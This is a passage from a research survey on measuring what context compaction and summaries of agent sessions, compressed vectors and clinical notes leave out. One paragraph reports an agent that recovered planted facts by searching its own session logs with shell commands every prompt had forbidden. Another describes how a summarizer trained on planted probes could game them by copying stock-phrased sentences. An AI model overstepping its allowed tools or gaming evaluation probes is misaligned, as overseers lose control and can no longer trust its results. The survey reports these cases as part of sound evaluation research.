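Because a model can obey a rule it has never seen, Wang and colleagues correct the behaviour score in much the way that a tester corrects a probe score for guessing. They define *effective retention* as

ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full).

Here c_comp is the share of compliant answers after compaction, c_full is the share with the full history and no constraint in it, and c_ub is the share when the constraint follows the summary, right before the question. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt in the tool-use setting, these were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so

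ER = (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 14.6 / 52.3 ≈ 28%.

An ER of 1 is supposed to mean that compaction lost nothing, but even the full history falls well short of it. With the full history, including the constraint, the model complied only 65.1% of the time. Using that rate as c_comp gives an ER of 36%, so a summary that worked as well as the full history would appear to have lost nearly two thirds. Measured against the full history, this compactor preserved 14.6 of the 19 percentage points that the constraint added to compliance. A different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, complied more often when it answered from summaries made with the Anthropic prompt than from the full history (59.8% against 45.7%), presumably because a constraint is easier to follow in a short text.

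Small values of ER don't mean much either. LLMLingua-2 kept none of the planted constraints in the tool-use setting but still got an ER of 7.5%. Shortening the history can itself change a model's answers, and the formula has no baseline for that. A summary of the same history without the constraint would provide one.

The two-choice format probably doesn't cause the problem. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with six constraints and let the model write freely or call tools. After compaction, the model complied in 31.8% of the cases that the judge could decide, compared with 99.7% when the constraint came after the summary.

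### Keeping constraints outside the summary

If the summarizer can't reliably keep constraints, another program can store them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a list. After compaction, the system attached this list to the summary. The list contained 93.7% of the planted constraints in the tool-use setting, 95.1% in research and 90.3% in chat, and compliance rose to between 93.4% and 96.3%.

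This works well partly because the extractor answers one question about one message, without having to weigh a constraint against a hundred thousand tokens of other material. The test also favours the extractor, because its job is to find instructions that last beyond the current task and the planted sentences open with a phrase about the rest of the session. A remark like "I'd rather you left the billing code alone" would be harder to detect. The retention figure doesn't count false entries, and the procedure, as described, adds constraints without removing any. In Yue's case, the instruction not to delete emails would stay on the list even after she had approved the deletions.

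The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would also miss a rule that the agent finds in a document. It protects only constraints, so compaction can still drop a measured value or the reason for a decision.

### Factory's questions about work in progress

Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) uses questions about real coding sessions instead of planted items. Factory is a vendor testing its own product against compression from OpenAI and Anthropic. At each of several hundred points in the sessions, Factory asked the agent four questions, such as what the original error message was, which files it had changed, what it should do next and what it had decided about a database problem. GPT-5.2 graded the replies from 0 to 5 on six qualities. Factory's method averaged 3.70, Anthropic's 3.44 and OpenAI's 3.35. All three did worst at keeping track of files, scoring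 between 2.19 and 2.45.

None of the four questions is about which of the user's instructions still apply. One of the six grades is for instruction following, and all three methods scored at least 4.92 on it. Factory writes that this grade catches cases where compression lost the user's requirements, but the grading method makes that doubtful. The judge sees the question, the reply, the compacted history and sometimes the right answer, and grades whether the reply follows the requested format and stated constraints. If the summary has dropped an instruction to leave one module alone, the judge may see no trace of it, so a summary could lose every side constraint and still score close to 5.

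Factory's summaries have sections for the session's purpose, changed files, decisions and next steps, which nearly match the topics of its four questions. Factory doesn't describe training on the questions, and both lists may reflect one view of what a coding agent needs. If so, the test can't detect what that view leaves out. Factory argues that fixed sections prevent silent losses because the summarizer has to fill each one or visibly leave it empty. The ConPact results only partly support this, since retention with a section for constraints was 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another.

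The two studies tested different summaries. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic's prompt to models from other companies, while Factory used Anthropic's own compression service on coding sessions. Together, their results don't show that Factory's summaries drop side constraints, or that the ConPact summaries would do well on questions about files and next steps. Planting constraints in Factory's sessions and scoring each summary on both the constraints and the questions would settle whether summaries that do well on the questions also drop constraints.

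### When planted items stand for real ones

When testers plant items, they know the source contained them and can count how often they disappear. Studies of clinical notes also remove known facts from finished notes, but this tests the checker rather than the writer. Losses of real content are much harder to count because the content must first be identified in the source. Salle and colleagues had a model search 44 real coding sessions for constraints that users had given before a compaction. It found 269, and any it missed were left out of the count. One judge model estimated that 19% of the constraints were lost, and another estimated 24.5%.

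Both figures are far below the 83% that the ConPact compactors lost on average, partly because over a third of the 269 instructions described what to build, and the summaries lost only 6.2% of those. Losses were higher, though still well below 83%, for instructions about how to work (35.9%) and what to leave alone (36.8%). The models and prompts also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how unrealistic planting is, but it is a good reason not to treat ConPact's 17% survival rate as a forecast. The results agree more closely on which instructions are lost, since process constraints also tended to do worst in ConPact.

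Retention rates can also differ greatly depending on what is planted. *Facts as First Class Objects*, which promotes its own memory design, describes a test with 20 constraints in a simulated project conversation of 88 turns. The model kept 91% of them after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. The first compaction shortened the text by a factor of about 9, compared with an average of 182 for the ConPact compactors. The constraints were also decisions about the project itself, such as never using a certain database for caching, which a summary of the project would naturally mention. Other tests could usefully copy the choice of constraints that went against common practice, such as seven retries instead of the usual three, because a model that had lost them couldn't comply by default.

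Wang and colleagues' planted constraints are less natural because they inserted each one into a finished history and left everything else unchanged. If the first message now demands bullet points, the assistant may still write paragraphs for hundreds of turns without the user complaining. A careful summarizer might infer that the rule no longer holds. The constraints from GitHub issues avoid this problem because the agents had them from the start. Retention of those constraints was low too, which suggests that the mismatch isn't the main cause of the losses.

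The writer may also recognize a planted item. If a sentence doesn't fit its surroundings, the writer could keep it because it stands out, which makes the note look better than it is, or drop it as noise. Recognition becomes a much bigger problem if anyone uses planted items for training. Suppose a writer is rewarded for every planted constraint it keeps, and they all begin with "For the rest of this session". It can learn to copy any sentence that starts this way and score 100%, while still losing a user's casual request to leave the billing code alone. The planted items have then become probes that the writer is optimized for, so the tester needs new items of different kinds and with different wording.

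The number of planted items can also be misleading. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes two long runs in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to carry ten planted facts through repeated compactions. Of 246 summaries, 55 contained all ten facts and 191 contained none, because the facts came as a block and the summarizer kept or dropped the block whole. A tester therefore learns about as much from ten facts in a block as from one. If a compactor loses a tenth of such items, a test with 20 items that are kept or dropped independently has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of revealing at least one loss, while a test with 20 items in a single block has only a 10% chance.

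The same experiment shows why the tester should check the summaries for planted items, not only the agent's final work. In one run, 106 of 108 summaries contained none of the ten planted facts, yet the agent's final report listed them all. The agent had searched the saved logs of its own session and copied the facts from them, using shell commands that every prompt had forbidden.

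## Reconstructing the source from the note

A reconstruction test covers the whole source, while a planted item shows only whether a note kept that item. The tester gives only the note to a model, called the decoder, asks it to write out the original, and compares the result with the source. Nobody has to write questions or choose facts beforehand, so the comparison includes content that no probe covers.

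The idea is older than language models. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2021) describes a 1998 experiment in which Hovy and Lin had three people guess a document letter by letter. One could see the document, one had only a summary, and one had nothing. The fewer guesses the person with the summary needed compared with the others, the more the summary conveyed. The number of guesses differed by about a factor of ten from one player to the next. But the player with nothing sometimes took over three hours, which made the game too slow for regular use.

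Most of the recent tests involve notes that people can't read. A compressor turns a passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model takes these as input instead of the text. Rebuilding the passage from the vectors is one of the few ways to find out what they contain.

### Rebuilding a passage from vectors

*Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) studies xRAG, which compresses a passage into a single vector. A fixed encoder, built for finding similar documents, produces a vector, and a small trainable bridge converts it into a form that a language model, here Mistral-7B, can take as input. The bridge learns first by reconstructing passages and then by doing tasks such as answering questions, so questions only partly shape these notes.

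They prompted Mistral to write out the passage each vector encoded and compared the result with the original in two ways. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, so a good paraphrase scores well. The other measure was the share of named entities, such as people, dates and numbers, that reappeared exactly. The table gives results for 450 passages that were not in xRAG's training data.

| | One vector per passage | One vector per sentence |
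|---|---|---|
| Similarity, 1 sentence | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Similarity, 5 sentences | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Similarity, 10 sentences | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Entities preserved, all lengths | 28% | 19% |

With one vector per passage, reconstructions of the longer texts had a similarity of at least 0.70 to the originals, but only 28% of entities were preserved overall. The reconstructions usually had the right topic but not the details. Similarity was also higher for ten sentences than for one, even though a single vector can't hold ten sentences more completely. Łajewska and colleagues think this is because xRAG was trained mostly on longer passages. Generic sentences on the right topic may also be more likely to match something in a longer text.

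The second column shows that a poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the note lost the content. One vector per sentence gives a ten-sentence passage ten times as much room, yet the score fell to 0.31 because Mistral hadn't learned to combine several such vectors.

Łajewska and colleagues then changed the training of their own xRAG reproduction, which had preserved 13% of entities with one vector per sentence. Training the bridge on single sentences raised this to 20%. Adding a second training step, with passages split into sentences and one vector for each, raised it to 50%, and similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.63. Numbers, the hardest kind of entity to preserve, improved from 9% to 50%. The encoder stayed the same, so its output must already have contained many of the details that the old bridge failed to pass on in a usable form.

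The improvement did not carry over to every task. With one vector per sentence, the share of right answers on TriviaQA, a question-answering dataset, rose from 12% to 52%, but the quality score for summaries of scientific papers fell from 0.760 to 0.696. The quality score was also a poor measure of lost detail. When the original xRAG compressed whole papers into one vector, that score fell only from 0.834 to 0.803, while a separate score for how well the papers supported the summaries' claims fell from 0.97 to 0.39.

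### The gist-token failures and later repairs

*A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already found that good answers to questions could accompany poor recall. It tested gist tokens, special tokens whose internal states replace a stretch of text. With one gist token for every four ordinary tokens, the best design scored 40.3 on questions about long documents, compared with 41.6 for a model that could see the full text. On tests of exact recall, it scored 40.6, compared with 93.9 for the full-text model.

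They also trained two decoders to recover the original tokens from the same gist tokens. The strong one was a full 8-billion-parameter language model and the weak one had a single layer.

| Text tokens per gist token | Strong decoder | Weak decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.3% | 53.9% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 19.2% |
| 16 | 19.3% | 9.6% |
| 32 | 10.0% | 5.1% |

The gap between the columns comes entirely from the decoders. The strong decoder may extract more information from the gist tokens, or it may fill in more of the text using learned language patterns. These accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

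Deng and colleagues identified three ways the compression failed. They called the first "lost by the boundary". The model processes text in segments, and it did worst at the start of each one, where it depends most on gist tokens. On a set of maths problems, it scored about 50% when the answer began in the middle of a segment and 32% when it began at a boundary.

The second, "lost if surprise", matters most for omissions. The researchers took documents about a particular subject and inserted a sentence giving the special food of either that subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At a compression ratio of four, the model recalled both kinds about 90% of the time. At eight, it recalled 50.7% of the subjects' foods and 35.8% of Mr. Tree's. At the higher ratio, the compressor was more likely to lose a detail that didn't fit the rest of the document.

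In the third, "lost along the way", the model began recalling a long string correctly and then went wrong. It got the first eight digits of a 32-digit identifier right 77.3% of the time, but the whole identifier only 38.2% of the time.

Deng and colleagues later added a training reward for reconstructing the text behind each gist token. At a ratio of four, exact recall rose from 40.6 to 62.0, while the score on long-document questions rose only from 40.3 to 40.8. At a ratio of 32, recall rose only from 11.9 to 13.1. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, found more generally that vectors from models trained only to predict the next token contained little of the input, while vectors from models trained to regenerate the input could hold nearly all of it.

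Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, redesigned the compressor instead. They found that many gist tokens in an older system, ICAE, drew on the same parts of the text and left other parts thinly covered. Their system, ComprExIT, divides the text's content among its vectors according to a shared plan. It also draws on every layer of the language model, because some details fade before the last layer.

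### Reconstruction beside question answering

Ye and colleagues trained several compressors in the same way, first on general text and then on six question-answering datasets. The compressors did not receive the question when compressing a passage, but training rewarded vectors that helped a model answer it. The vectors are therefore probe-optimized notes, and there is a separate measurement of how much of the source they hold.

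In one test, the language model that normally reads the vectors had to reproduce the passage exactly. Its loss was the average of −log p over the passage's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss was higher for compressors with lower question-answering scores.

That agreement could arise because some vectors suit this reader, so the researchers used a method from Badger to train a much smaller decoder from scratch for each compressor. All three compressors in the table used a compression ratio of four.

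| Compressor | Question-answering score (F1) | Reconstruction loss, new decoder |
|---|---|---|
| ICAE | 65.9 | 4.29 |
| 500x | 64.5 | 4.18 |
| ComprExIT | 72.9 | 0.64 |

ComprExIT ranks first on both measures. The order of the other two differs between the measures, but only by a small margin that could be noise. The sizes of the gaps differ much more. A loss of 4.29 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.4% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.64 corresponds to 53%. ComprExIT's seven-point advantage over ICAE in question answering gives little indication of a difference that large.

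Some of that difference may come from how easy the vectors are to decode. Each ComprExIT vector starts from a short run of tokens in their original order, which a small decoder can probably learn to decode quickly. The other two methods' vectors may hold more of the passage than this decoder could extract in 10,000 training steps.

Question answering can also overstate how much a compressed text retains. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ComprExIT scored 76.5, slightly above the 75.9 of a version that was given the uncompressed text. Compressed vectors can't contain more of a passage than the passage itself, so the score must partly depend on how easily the model can use its input.

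### What the decoder supplies itself

Ye and colleagues also convert the loss into a ratio that is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a uniform guess among the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. ICAE's ratio is 0.635, which sounds as if its vectors preserved almost two thirds of the text. But a language model does far better than a uniform guess without any note, because it knows grammar, stock phrases and many facts. A fairer baseline is the same decoder without the note:

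gain = log p(source | note) − log p(source).

Suppose a hospital letter includes the phrase "do not hesitate to contact us" and the sentence "The ward's extension is 4417". A decoder might give these probabilities to "us" and "4417".

| | No note | Note omits both | Note includes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "us" | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| "4417" | 0.01% | 0.01% | 90% |

When the note omits both, the decoder still writes the polite phrase correctly but fills in the wrong four-digit extension. The letter looks complete, and most of its words match the original. Including the phrase in the note yields a gain of only log(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 0.04, using natural logarithms, while including the extension yields log(0.90 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.1. Both gains are zero if the note omits them.

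Like SELD, the detector of lost evidence described earlier, this measure compares a model's predictions given two texts, but the model predicts the source rather than the answer to one question.

This baseline has the same weakness as testing a reader with an empty note, because a real note can give the decoder clues to facts the note omits. Egan and colleagues found a mild example of this in an article about a gray whale that swam from Russia to Mexico. Their summary didn't contain the words "Pacific" or "journey", but it made both easier to predict. A decoder trained on text about this whale might also supply the distance, and the note would get credit for it. Changing the facts in the source helps here, as it does when testing with questions.

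### Tests on readable summaries

Two older measures apply the correction to ordinary summaries. One is BLANC, introduced by Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020) in *Fill in the BLANC*. It hides words in a document and scores a summary by how many more of them a language model restores with the summary than without it. BLANC agreed with human ratings of summaries about as well as ROUGE, without needing human-written summaries for comparison.

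Egan and colleagues use probabilities instead of counting correct words. Their Information Difference is the gain defined above, with the small language model GPT-2 as the decoder. The values of −log p for an excerpt from the whale article were as follows:

| What GPT-2 saw first | −log p of the excerpt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 580 |
| A nonsensical summary | 540 |
| A good summary | 482 |
| The excerpt itself | 52 |

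The good summary has a gain of 98. The largest realistic gain is 528, because GPT-2 leaves 52 unexplained even when it is given the excerpt. The summary achieves 19% of that gain, a share that Egan and colleagues call the Shannon Score. In a sample of 100 news articles, no human-written summary scored above 40%. A low score is therefore normal for a good summary, and it means little unless it is compared with the score of another summary of similar length.

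The nonsensical summary claims that a humpback told "CNN mammals" about a website. It still gained 40, probably because it repeats words from the article. A false statement that uses the article's words can therefore score nearly half as well as a true one.

The gain agreed fairly well with expert ratings of whether summaries selected the important content. It agreed less well with human judgments of coverage, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.48 on two older collections, neither statistically significant. Egan and colleagues point out that the judges measured coverage of a reference summary rather than the document, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

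Larger versions of GPT-2 predicted the documents better, but the improvement was about the same with and without a summary. An uncorrected reconstruction score would therefore have improved even though the summaries had not changed.

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures the connection in the other direction, by how much more probable a summary is given its own source than given other documents. Each summary answered a known query, and this score, divided by the summary's length in tokens, closely tracked how well a second model performed with the summaries (R² = 0.71).

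This score can miss omissions because it cannot exceed log N, where N is the number of documents compared. With 20 patient records, the ceiling is about 3. A summary that includes the patient's unusual name may match only one record, so it can reach the ceiling without mentioning any treatment. The score can therefore show that a note belongs to its source without showing that the note preserves the source's content.

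*Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) describes a test closer to the one for vectors. A program deletes characters or tokens, and a language model rebuilds the text from what remains. A summary of limited length serves as a comparison. The goal is to recover the original wording, which suits shortened text better than summaries, because a summary can paraphrase every fact correctly and still not let the model recover the source's sentences.

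### A short fact in a long source

Suppose the hospital letter has 1,000 tokens and a decoder with a good note has an average loss of 2.000. If the writer deletes the extension number from the note, the total loss rises by 9.1 and the average becomes 2.009. A slightly better description of the waiting room could easily lower the loss by more than that, and the score would improve even though the note no longer included the letter's only phone number.

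The same arithmetic applies to ComprExIT's average loss of 0.64. A decoder would get that result if it assigned the right token a probability of 1 in 93% of cases and one in 10,000 in the other 7%, which could include every name and number. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but the average doesn't rule this one out, so it can't show whether ComprExIT fixed the "lost if surprise" failure.

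Adding up the losses instead of averaging them makes a single large loss easier to see, but the total still depends on how unpredictable the missing text is rather than how important it is. An eight-digit invoice number that the decoder can't guess adds about 18 to the loss. In "The patient is not allergic to penicillin", the word "not" might have a 30% chance without the note, so losing it adds only 1.2. A writer trained to maximize reconstruction within a tight length limit would prioritize the invoice number over the "not".

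Reporting the gain separately for each sentence or type of fact avoids part of this problem. Łajewska and colleagues reported separate figures for entities, which revealed losses that the similarity score had hidden. Reconstruction can't show which facts matter, so someone still has to judge that.

### Changing one fact in the source

A tester who already has a particular fact in mind can test for it more directly. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes that fact in the source and checks whether the note becomes less probable. For example, it changes "Nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" to "Nearly two thirds". The note should become less probable if it repeats the original figure, and stay about as probable if it omits the figure.

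A language model reads the source X and gives a probability to each token of a fixed note S. If ℓ(S | X) is the average log probability per token and X′ is the altered source, the test computes

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

A small Δ suggests that the note omits the fact. The test scores the note given the source, not the source given the note, so it doesn't reconstruct anything. Like average reconstruction loss, it has the weakness that a two-word fact in a long note has little effect on the average.

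Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. In each pair, one summary contained a chosen fact and the other omitted it but kept the rest. The facts were reasons for decisions, qualifications, quantities, and statements about time, cause or comparison. They report results as AUROC, the chance that the test gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen summary that omits its fact than to a randomly chosen summary that includes it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The ranges in the table cover four language models.

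| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One altered version of the fact | 0.713–0.779 |
| Average over up to three altered versions | 0.764–0.825 |
| Alterations that belong to other facts | 0.533–0.553 |
| Deleting the fact from the source | 0.731–0.787 |
| Deleting unrelated text | 0.493–0.527 |
| One altered version, adjusted for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

The third and fifth rows show that the signal depends on the chosen fact, not on the mere presence of an edit. Deleting the fact worked about as well as inventing one alternative. The best method that compared only the fact and the summary, without altering the source, reached 0.640. But several of these rival methods were local adaptations of published ones, so their results are weak evidence of how well the originals would do.

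The last row is the most damaging. Karkehabadi and colleagues also rewrote the fact without changing its meaning, which also made the notes less probable. When they subtracted the effect of rewording from the effect of changing the fact, the AUROC fell to 0.591–0.624. Much of the original signal may therefore come from shared wording, so a note that states the fact in different words from the source could be mistaken for one that omits it. The size of the fall is approximate because the adjusted figures cover only 76 pairs, after four with no usable paraphrase were excluded.

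Karkehabadi and colleagues call their method a complementary signal. Its score is not a probability that the fact is present, and the tester has to choose which fact to check. The controlled omissions came from fixed editing rules, and a summary that states a fact vaguely instead of omitting it may be harder to classify.

### Should a note reproduce its source?

One could object that reconstruction tests for the wrong thing, because a good note leaves things out. A nurse taking over a ward needs to know what to do tonight, and a handover note that let her reconstruct the whole patient file would be a bad one.

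Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, give this view a precise form for communication between AI systems. Let X be the source, C the context that sender and receiver share, and F the future outcome that the receiver has to predict. What the message should preserve is the *predictive state*,

S_X = P(F | X, C),

which is the full set of probabilities for F given the source and the context. If two sources lead to the same probabilities, the receiver has no reason to distinguish them, however different they look.

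They prove that this state is sufficient and minimal. It is sufficient because, once the receiver has S_X and C, the source adds nothing to the prediction of F. It is minimal because S_X can be worked out from any other sufficient message. When predictions are scored by their log probability, the harm done by a message equals the information about F that it loses.

Wang and Dai also divide a receiver's errors into three parts. The first comes from useful information that the message lost, the second from a type of model that can't use what remains, and the third from a particular model that falls short of what its type can do. This division applies to reconstruction too. When Mistral failed to combine several xRAG vectors, much of the error belonged to the second or third part, and a better bridge recovered many of the missing details.

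The argument is sound for a known F, but people can seldom list a note's uses in advance, and Wang and Dai state that the predictive state generally changes if the target changes. If F is the source itself, preserving the predictive state amounts to exact reconstruction, so the theory includes both positions, and whoever applies it chooses F.

Repeated notes make that choice harder. Wang and Dai show that a state that is minimal for a fixed stretch of the future may not contain enough to update itself as that stretch moves forward. Suppose a patient's stitches have to come out in ten days, and each nurse writes down only what the next shift needs. The first note can omit the stitches without affecting that night's care. Every later nurse works from the previous note, so on the tenth day nobody knows about them. Targeting the entire future solves this in theory, since the state can then always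 update itself, but the writer would have to anticipate everything that might matter.

That difficulty is a reason to want a general measure. *COSMIC* (2024) proposes judging summaries by their mutual information with the source, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It proves upper and lower bounds on the error rate of any task done from the summaries. But, as with R in the 100-fact example, summaries that keep very different sets of facts can get the same score, so bounds based on it can't show whether a particular allergy or deadline was kept.

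A tester who accepts Wang and Dai's argument can still use reconstruction, provided that the goal is not the score but a list of the passages that the note did not help the decoder reconstruct. Someone who knows how people will use the note can then decide which of those omissions were deliberate. For example, the nurse's colleague would cross the patient's old invoice numbers off the list and put the stitches back in the note.

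## Comparing notes with references and lists of source facts

Deciding which missing passages matter requires a standard for what the note should contain. One standard is a *reference*, a note that a person wrote on the same source. It reflects what that person thought worth including, but it lacks whatever they forgot. The other is a *fact list*, an itemized list of what the source establishes, which somebody writes without looking at the note under test. It can include what a reference writer forgot, but somebody then has to decide which of its facts are important.

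### Weighting facts by how many people include them

People who summarize the same document rarely choose exactly the same facts. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed the Pyramid method, which uses these differences to weight facts. Several people each write a reference summary, and an annotator breaks the references into content units, short statements that each writer may have worded differently. A unit's weight is the number of references that contain it.

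Suppose four doctors each summarize the same consultation, and a tester compares a new note with their summaries.

| Content unit | Weight | In the new note? |
|---|---|---|
| The shoulder is strained | 4 | Yes |
| Ibuprofen, 400 mg, three times a day | 4 | Yes |
| Return if the arm goes numb | 3 | No |
| Allergic to penicillin | 2 | No |
| Lives alone | 1 | Yes |
| Once reacted to latex gloves | 0 | No |

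The version of the score in *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018) divides the note's total weight by the largest total that the same number of units could reach. The note's three units weigh 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the three heaviest weigh 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, so the score is 9/11, or 82%.

*Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) describes the Pyramid score as essentially a measure of recall, but whether it measures recall depends on the denominator. With the formula above, a note that contains only the diagnosis scores 4/4, or 100%. To measure omissions, a tester should divide by the total weight of all the units, which is 14. The note in the table then scores 64%, and the note with only the diagnosis scores 29%.

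The latex reaction has a weight of zero because none of the four doctors wrote it down. Adding it to the note would not raise the score with the second denominator and would lower it from 82% to 69% (9/13) with the first. More references would help, since a fifth doctor might mention it. According to *Artemis* (2020), Nenkova and Passonneau observed that the number of units keeps growing as people write more references.

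However, references are expensive. *QAPyramid* (2024) notes that the original method needs several references and expert annotators, and that a later version works with only one reference. With one reference, every unit has the same weight, and a fact that the reference's writer left out doesn't count. This loses much of the method's purpose, because Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, in *The Pyramid Method*, wanted a measure that allows for equally good summaries with different content.

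*Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) compares each summary with a single reference and defines an omission as content that the reference includes and the summary lacks. At least 70% of the summaries by each pretrained model tested had an omission. In one example, Adam and Karen worry that their friend May is depressed, and Karen plans to ask a psychologist friend for advice. A model's summary leaves out that this friend is a psychologist, which counts as an omission because the reference includes it. The summary also mentions May's refusal to see a specialist, but the reference doesn't, so the method would not have counted an omission if the model had left that out.

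### Learning from clinicians' past summaries

A new note usually has no reference, since writing one is the work the model is supposed to save. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) instead used old references to train a model to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician's summary would cover.

The data came from 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic medical centre. For each admission, the source was all the notes from the stay except the discharge summary. The reference was the "brief hospital course", the part of the discharge summary in which a clinician recounts the main events. GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million source sentences with the reference and gave the sentence one of three labels.

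| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Not related | Supports no statement in the summary | 63.5% |
| Indirectly related | Supports a statement but adds a value, time or method that the summary lacks | 30.5% |
| Directly included | States the same fact as the summary | 5.9% |

The model learned to give high scores to sentences with either of the last two labels. It uses a sentence's wording, its position in the record, how often it recurs and the sentences around it. To check a new summary, the system scores every sentence in the record and keeps the 100 highest-scoring distinct sentences. A language model then compares each one with the new summary and labels it, and reviewers see the sentences labeled "not related".

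A check takes under 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13. Having a language model score every sentence costs about six times as much, and the difference grows with the length of the record.

In 750 held-out admissions, the trained model's top 100 sentences included 52.2% of those that belonged in the clinician's summary, according to GPT-5-mini's labels. GPT-5-mini did almost as well (51.9%) when it scored the sentences without seeing that summary. Much of the shortfall comes from the cutoff. In an average admission, about 219 of 595 sentences had one of the two positive labels, so the top 100 could include fewer than half of them. Keeping 400 sentences raised the figure to 91.9%, but a language model would then have to check four times as many. A version trained only on directly included sentences placed 78.5% of them in the top 100, compared with 57.7% for GPT-5-mini.

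These figures measure how well the system finds sentences that belong in a summary. Nobody has measured what share of a summary's omissions it finds, because clinicians would have had to read whole records of about 580 sentences each. The labels are also imperfect. When Lin and colleagues used clinicians' own labels for 300 sentences, neither their main model nor GPT-5-mini clearly outperformed the other at ranking them.

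The review burden is easier to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries of 25 admissions, and two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each summary. They did the same for a rival system in which GPT-5-mini scored the importance of every sentence.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 (56%) | 83 of 250 (33%) |
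| Candidates that both confirmed | 71 of 250 (28%) | 17 of 250 (7%) |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

A clinician who reads ten OmitEHR candidates can therefore expect about three omissions that both reviewers would accept, or nearly six that at least one would. When the clinicians rejected a candidate, they usually thought it unimportant. The system found about 25 uncovered sentences per summary, so a full review would take longer than the test did. The clinicians may have confirmed too many candidates, because each one came with a model's explanation of its background and Lin and colleagues included no sentences that they knew weren't omissions.

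OmitEHR can miss a lost detail even when the sentence containing it ranks highly. If the record gives the dose of an antibiotic and the summary mentions only the antibiotic, the sentence with the dose is labeled "indirectly related", so reviewers never see it. A quarter of the top-ranked sentences in the 25 admissions had this label. The system also learns clinicians' habits, including bad ones. If past summaries rarely mentioned who would look after the patient at home, sentences about that will rank low.

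### How far to trust a reference

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 reference notes from two public collections of staged medical consultations. A model, instructed to accept valid paraphrases, compared each note with its consultation transcript. It counted a difference as material if the difference could change how someone understood or treated the patient.

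| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reference notes | 53 | 45 |
| Notes with a material discrepancy | 53 | 45 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Missing facts among these, per note | 5.8 | 4.1 |

The other discrepancies were errors, unsupported statements, and guesses stated as certainties. In one consultation, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A tester who uses such a reference won't notice when a new note omits the same facts as the reference, and may mark the note down for leaving out one of the reference's errors.

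The finding that every note had a material discrepancy depends on one model's strict standard. PriMock57's notes are also deliberately brief, so many of the missing facts may have been reasonable to leave out. Brevity doesn't explain the outright errors, though, and the PriMock57 notes averaged 2.6 material errors each.

### Building and grading a fact list

Fox and colleagues made their own standard from the transcripts. A model that saw no note listed the facts in each consultation, one per item, each with a short supporting quotation. Three more model calls then checked that the transcript supported the facts, that they mattered clinically, and that nothing had come from outside the transcript. A list with serious faults got one revision, and the researchers discarded it if the faults remained.

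They tested the method on consultations they had written themselves and already had fact lists for, and the model recovered 646 of 650 facts (99.4%). Real recordings were harder. On PriMock57, the first version of the method produced an unusable list for 19 of 57 consultations, partly because it turned garbled speech into definite facts. After they corrected the prompt, the input and the rule for discarding lists, that number fell to four.

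The model's lists were also longer than the human ones, averaging 42 required facts instead of 24. Some of the extra items were valuable, such as advice on when to seek help, which the human authors had forgotten to list. Others were context that a competent clinician could leave out. A note can therefore omit many items on a long list and still be good, so the tester needs to know which items matter.

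Grading importance turned out to be difficult. When two advanced models graded the same 171 items without detailed guidance, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with three grades:

- **Critical:** getting the fact wrong could plausibly change the patient's care or create a safety risk, as with a drug allergy.
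- **Supporting:** the error would weaken the record but probably not change what happens next, as with the fact that a patient lives alone.
- **Peripheral:** the error would have no plausible consequence for care.

Two models using the rubric reached a kappa of 0.66. This was a different pair of models grading a larger set of items, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. A clinician from outside the study later used the rubric to grade 12 items, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one step on three.

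These grades are based on the consequences of omitting a fact, whereas a Pyramid weight is based on how many references include it. In the shoulder example, the penicillin allergy is critical under the rubric even if no doctor mentions it, but its Pyramid weight is half that of the diagnosis because two of the doctors left it out.

### Why judges overlook omissions

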